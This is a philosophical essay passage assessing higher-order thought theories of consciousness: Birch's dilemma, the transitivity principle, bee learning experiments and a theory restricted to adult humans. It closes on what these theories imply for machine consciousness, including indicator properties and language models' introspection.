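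A version of Birch's problem helps explain why an intermediate notion of thought is so hard to justify. Suppose that when an adult thinks about a pain, the thought involves three ingredients besides detection: a simple concept of pain, an understanding of pain as mental, and a concept of oneself. The typist's unnoticed error suggests that detection alone isn't enough for consciousness. But if adults who report pains always have all three ingredients, their reports fit equally well with the hypothesis that consciousness requires any one of them, any two, or all three. That makes 2³ − 1 = 7 hypotheses. For any two of these, *H*₁ and *H*₂,

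> *P*(*H*₁ | reports) / *P*(*H*₂ | reports) = *P*(*H*₁) / *P*(*H*₂)

because both make the reports equally likely. Someone who initially thought that a simple concept was probably enough has no reason to change their mind, and neither does someone who thought the opposite. To choose between the hypotheses, we would need to know whether creatures with only some of the ingredients have experiences.

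### A principle that mentions no species

Berger and Mylopoulos reply in *HOTT and heavy* that Birch's dilemma doesn't threaten higher-order thought theory, because the theory starts from the transitivity principle rather than from facts about human brains. According to this principle, a conscious state is one whose subject is in some way aware of being in it. They consider the principle common sense, and neutral between humans and animals. If they are right, we can ask whether bees meet the same condition that we do, without having to weaken a human condition until bees can meet it.

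The neutral wording can't make the difference, because global workspace theory, on the ambitious interpretation, doesn't mention any species either. The reply works only if we have a reason, independent of studies of humans, to believe the transitivity principle.

Weisberg and Rosenthal's example of the unnoticed pain gives some common-sense support only to the claim that awareness is necessary for a state to be conscious. That claim could rule out conscious pain in an animal but could never establish it, and Birch's dilemma is about sufficient conditions. To conclude that animals with higher-order thoughts have experiences, Berger and Mylopoulos also need to claim that a suitable thought is enough to make a state conscious.

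Common sense doesn't establish this second claim. *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness are Empirically False* argues that two studies of metacognition refute it by showing that someone can be aware of a mental state without the state becoming conscious. A defender might interpret the studies differently, or say that the awareness was of the wrong kind. But if experiments can count for or against the claim, it is an empirical hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from whichever creatures the experimenters studied.

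Schwitzgebel argues that even the necessary condition is less obvious than it sounds. Being conscious of something can mean knowing about it or having an experience. The principle connects the two senses by saying that any state that is an experience is also one we know about. That may be true, but it isn't true by definition. If it were, there would be no point in looking for experimental support.

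The argument from the principle to higher-order representation needs a single sense of "aware" throughout. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) explain that this sense must be weak enough for every conscious state to involve awareness, but strong enough for awareness to require representation. People naturally say that a newborn in pain is aware of its pain, but they may mean only that the pain hurts, which gives no reason to think that the newborn represents it. If they mean something stronger, their claim is the one that the critic and the defender disagree about.

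A neutral condition can also fit every known case by accident. Schwitzgebel points out that all our examples of consciousness occurred within a billion kilometers of the Earth's surface. Humans and bees both meet this condition, but nobody thinks it is part of what consciousness is.

Berger and Mylopoulos accept that some rival theories may also be neutral between species, such as integrated information theory, which says that a system is conscious if it integrates information to a high enough degree. They consider it too undemanding because, on typical interpretations, it attributes consciousness even to logic gates, the simple switching circuits in computers. So the advantage they claim for their own theory comes from combining a neutral principle with a notion of thought that logic gates don't satisfy. The neutral principle doesn't specify that notion, and the original dilemma is about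 whether anyone can specify it.

### What human examples can establish

Rosenthal agrees that the theory doesn't depend on humans in the way Birch supposes. He thinks human examples only fix what the word "conscious" refers to. Without them, people would apply the word to other species on the basis of impressions, perhaps to several different properties. He adds that people who study animal behavior also rely on humans, since they look for behavior that would indicate a mental state in us. He doesn't think disagreement among theorists is a reason to avoid theories. Nobody had an acceptable theory of motion before modern physics, but people still needed one to understand motion.

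We can learn universal truths from local examples, but such examples can also mislead us. People learned the word "water" from rivers and wells, and chemists discovered that water is H₂O everywhere. But if people had learned the word "metal" from gold, copper and iron, they might have concluded that all metals are solid at room temperature. They would have discovered their mistake when they found mercury, because they could have seen that it shines and conducts electricity like other metals. We have no comparably clear way to recognize experience in a creature very different from us.

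Choosing human examples by verbal report may also favor Rosenthal's theory. He calls sincere verbal reports the "gold standard" for deciding whether a state is conscious. On his view, someone who reports being in pain expresses a thought that they are in pain. So every example chosen this way comes with a higher-order thought, whether or not such thoughts have anything to do with experience. Schwitzgebel compares this kind of reasoning to looking at the regulars at a masonic lodge and inferring that everyone is a freemason.

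Some people think they constantly feel their feet in their shoes, even when they aren't thinking about their feet. If they are right, most of those feelings go unreported. It's hard to test whether they are right, because checking whether you feel your feet may produce the feeling, just as opening a refrigerator turns on its light.

Rosenthal would reply that nothing is missing from the sample, because a state one is wholly unaware of isn't conscious in the ordinary sense. This reply is consistent, but it relies on the transitivity principle again, so the human examples give the principle no independent support.

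Most experiments on higher-order theories use humans or other vertebrates, such as monkeys. Schwitzgebel argues that even if higher-order representations turned out to be necessary and sufficient for consciousness in all these subjects, the theory could still fail for simpler creatures or machines. Simpler creatures might have experiences that arise in some other way. A machine might have the right representations but lack a biological feature that all vertebrates share. Experiments on vertebrates can't show whether consciousness requires that feature, because no subject lacks it.

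This is a problem for every theory of consciousness that relies on the same evidence, so it gives no reason to prefer a rival. But it affects the critic and the defender differently. The critic can refute a universal claim with one clear counterexample, without knowing anything about snails or octopuses, while the defender has to account for these animals too because the claim covers them.

### Studying animals without a complete theory

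Michael Tye, the first-order theorist, has tried to avoid the problem by setting theories aside. In his view, if an animal responds to a harmful stimulus as we do, and pain causes our behavior, we may infer that pain causes the animal's too, unless we have a reason to think otherwise. Birch objects that we need theories to apply this exception. Rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain can learn to avoid harmful stimuli, and so can a worm with 302 neurons. We can't decide whether these cases are exceptions without some view of what consciousness requires.

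Birch's proposal assumes only that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes a group of mental abilities easier to use. One candidate ability is learning that a puff of air to the eye will follow a tone after a one-second gap. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people learned this only if they were aware of the connection. When the tone and the puff overlapped, they could learn it without being aware of it. Another candidate is adjusting quickly when a cue starts to predict the opposite of what it did before.

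Researchers could look for these abilities in bees, then use masking to try to make the bees perceive a stimulus unconsciously. If the same mask disabled all of these abilities but left simpler kinds of learning intact, as it appears to in humans, that would be evidence that bees perceive some things consciously. When Birch wrote, researchers knew that bees quickly learn reversals and that honey bees can connect a smell with sugar that arrives about five seconds later. But it wasn't clear that they learned the length of the delay, and nobody had tested the effects of masking.

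Rosenthal's objection about signal strength applies here, because masking weakens a signal as well as making it unconscious. If researchers can control for this, the approach could provide what the human evidence lacks. A species with all of these abilities but no concept of itself would count against the hypotheses on which consciousness requires such a concept.

Birch's third candidate, learning connections between different senses, is also the kind of learning that Rosenthal thinks gives infants and animals thoughts about their sensations. In 2018, Ryan Scott and colleagues reported that people can learn to connect sights and sounds without consciously perceiving either. If so, on Rosenthal's theory, this learning doesn't require suitable higher-order thoughts about the sensations. But the sounds were spoken names, and Birch suspects that some participants consciously heard a sound without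 recognizing it as a name.

### A theory of adult humans only

A defender could give up the universal claim and say only that an adult human's mental state is conscious if and only if its subject has a suitable thought about being in it. This resembles the cautious interpretation of global workspace theory. Restricting the theory to all humans would not be enough, since it would still cover newborns.

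A higher-order thought theory restricted to adult humans escapes the dilemma. Adults have concepts of mental states, so the theory's defender can keep the demanding notion of thought without denying that newborns feel pain. The computer is irrelevant because it isn't an adult human. The typist is an adult human, but the typist's error signal isn't a thought on the demanding notion. The theory still faces Block's doubt about whether a thought alone could hurt.

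Birch mentions a milder restriction, which limits global workspace theory to the brains of living organisms. The same restriction on higher-order thought theory would exclude the computer but not the typist or the newborn, so the defender would still need an intermediate notion of thought. The defender would also have to explain why being alive matters.

The adults-only theory doesn't cover infants, animals or machines, the cases where people most want a theory. It also explains less about adults. If an adult's pain hurts because of a higher-order thought and a newborn's pain hurts for some other reason, the defender can't say that hurting simply *is* being the object of such a thought.

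Some scientific explanations apply to only one kind of thing. The temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its moving molecules, but the radiation in a hot oven has a temperature and contains no molecules. Physicists can still explain why both count as temperatures, because heat flows from hotter things to colder ones whatever they are made of. A defender of the restricted theory has no similar account of what makes both pains experiences. If someone found one, it would be a better candidate for a theory of consciousness, and higher-order thoughts would just be the way adult humans meet its conditions.

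The restricted theory also faces a problem about development. Suppose some process in a newborn's brain makes its pain conscious without a higher-order thought. If that process continues into adulthood, it should sometimes do the same for an adult's pain, and then the restricted theory is false. The defender has to say that the process stops or is no longer enough. That is possible, since the body does make some changes of this kind. For example, the form of hemoglobin babies are born with mostly gives way to the adult form within months. But blood tests show the change in hemoglobin, and nobody has comparable evidence that the basis of pain changes in this way.

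### What the standards imply for machines

Butlin and colleagues, who include Birch and Schwitzgebel, apply theories based on humans to machines. They think this is necessary for AI because developers can train a system to imitate human behavior even if it works very differently inside. They assume, only as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. This sets aside the worry that machines might lack some essential biological feature.

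They turn several theories into a list of 14 "indicator properties", and treat a system as more likely to be conscious the more of these it has. Four come from higher-order theories:

- perception that is noisy, or that the system can partly generate for itself, as in imagination
- monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise
- a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, which tends to believe what the monitor accepts
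- a way of coding perceptions that captures how similar they are to one another, as red is more like orange than like green

The list draws on Lau's theory and a related one by Stephen Fleming, not on Rosenthal's. None of the four indicators requires a concept of a mental state, so a robot could have them all without thinking that it was seeing something.

In 2023, Butlin and colleagues found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing AI systems, but no obvious barrier to building one. AI has advanced so much since then that the first finding is weak evidence about current systems. They also expected their list of indicators to change.

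Whether a machine counts as conscious under a higher-order thought theory depends heavily on what counts as a thought. On the thin notion, almost any computer qualifies, because it can read its own memory. On Lau's standard, a robot with unreliable cameras and a system of beliefs is a better candidate than a program that only processes text.

The demanding notion may favor a language model over a newborn. A language model can use the words "pain", "belief" and "seems" in many combinations, draw inferences from them, and explain how someone could be wrong about what is in a box. If such abilities are enough to have a concept, the model is more likely than a newborn to have a concept of pain as such. The demanding notion would then exclude newborns, who almost everyone believes feel pain, and might include a machine that many people think feels nothing.

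Besides having the concept, the model would have to apply it to its own current state in a way that seemed direct. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, Llama often confused changes to its internal activity with effects of the prompt, which suggests that at least one model was poor at recognizing its own states. A defender can also say that a model writing "I am in pain" is only producing a sentence.

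But on versions of the theory that allow false higher-order thoughts, a machine would need only a suitable thought that it was in pain. It wouldn't need to be good at recognizing its states, or even to have any pains. If a machine had that thought and felt nothing, it would be a counterexample even to the demanding notion, like the person imagined earlier.
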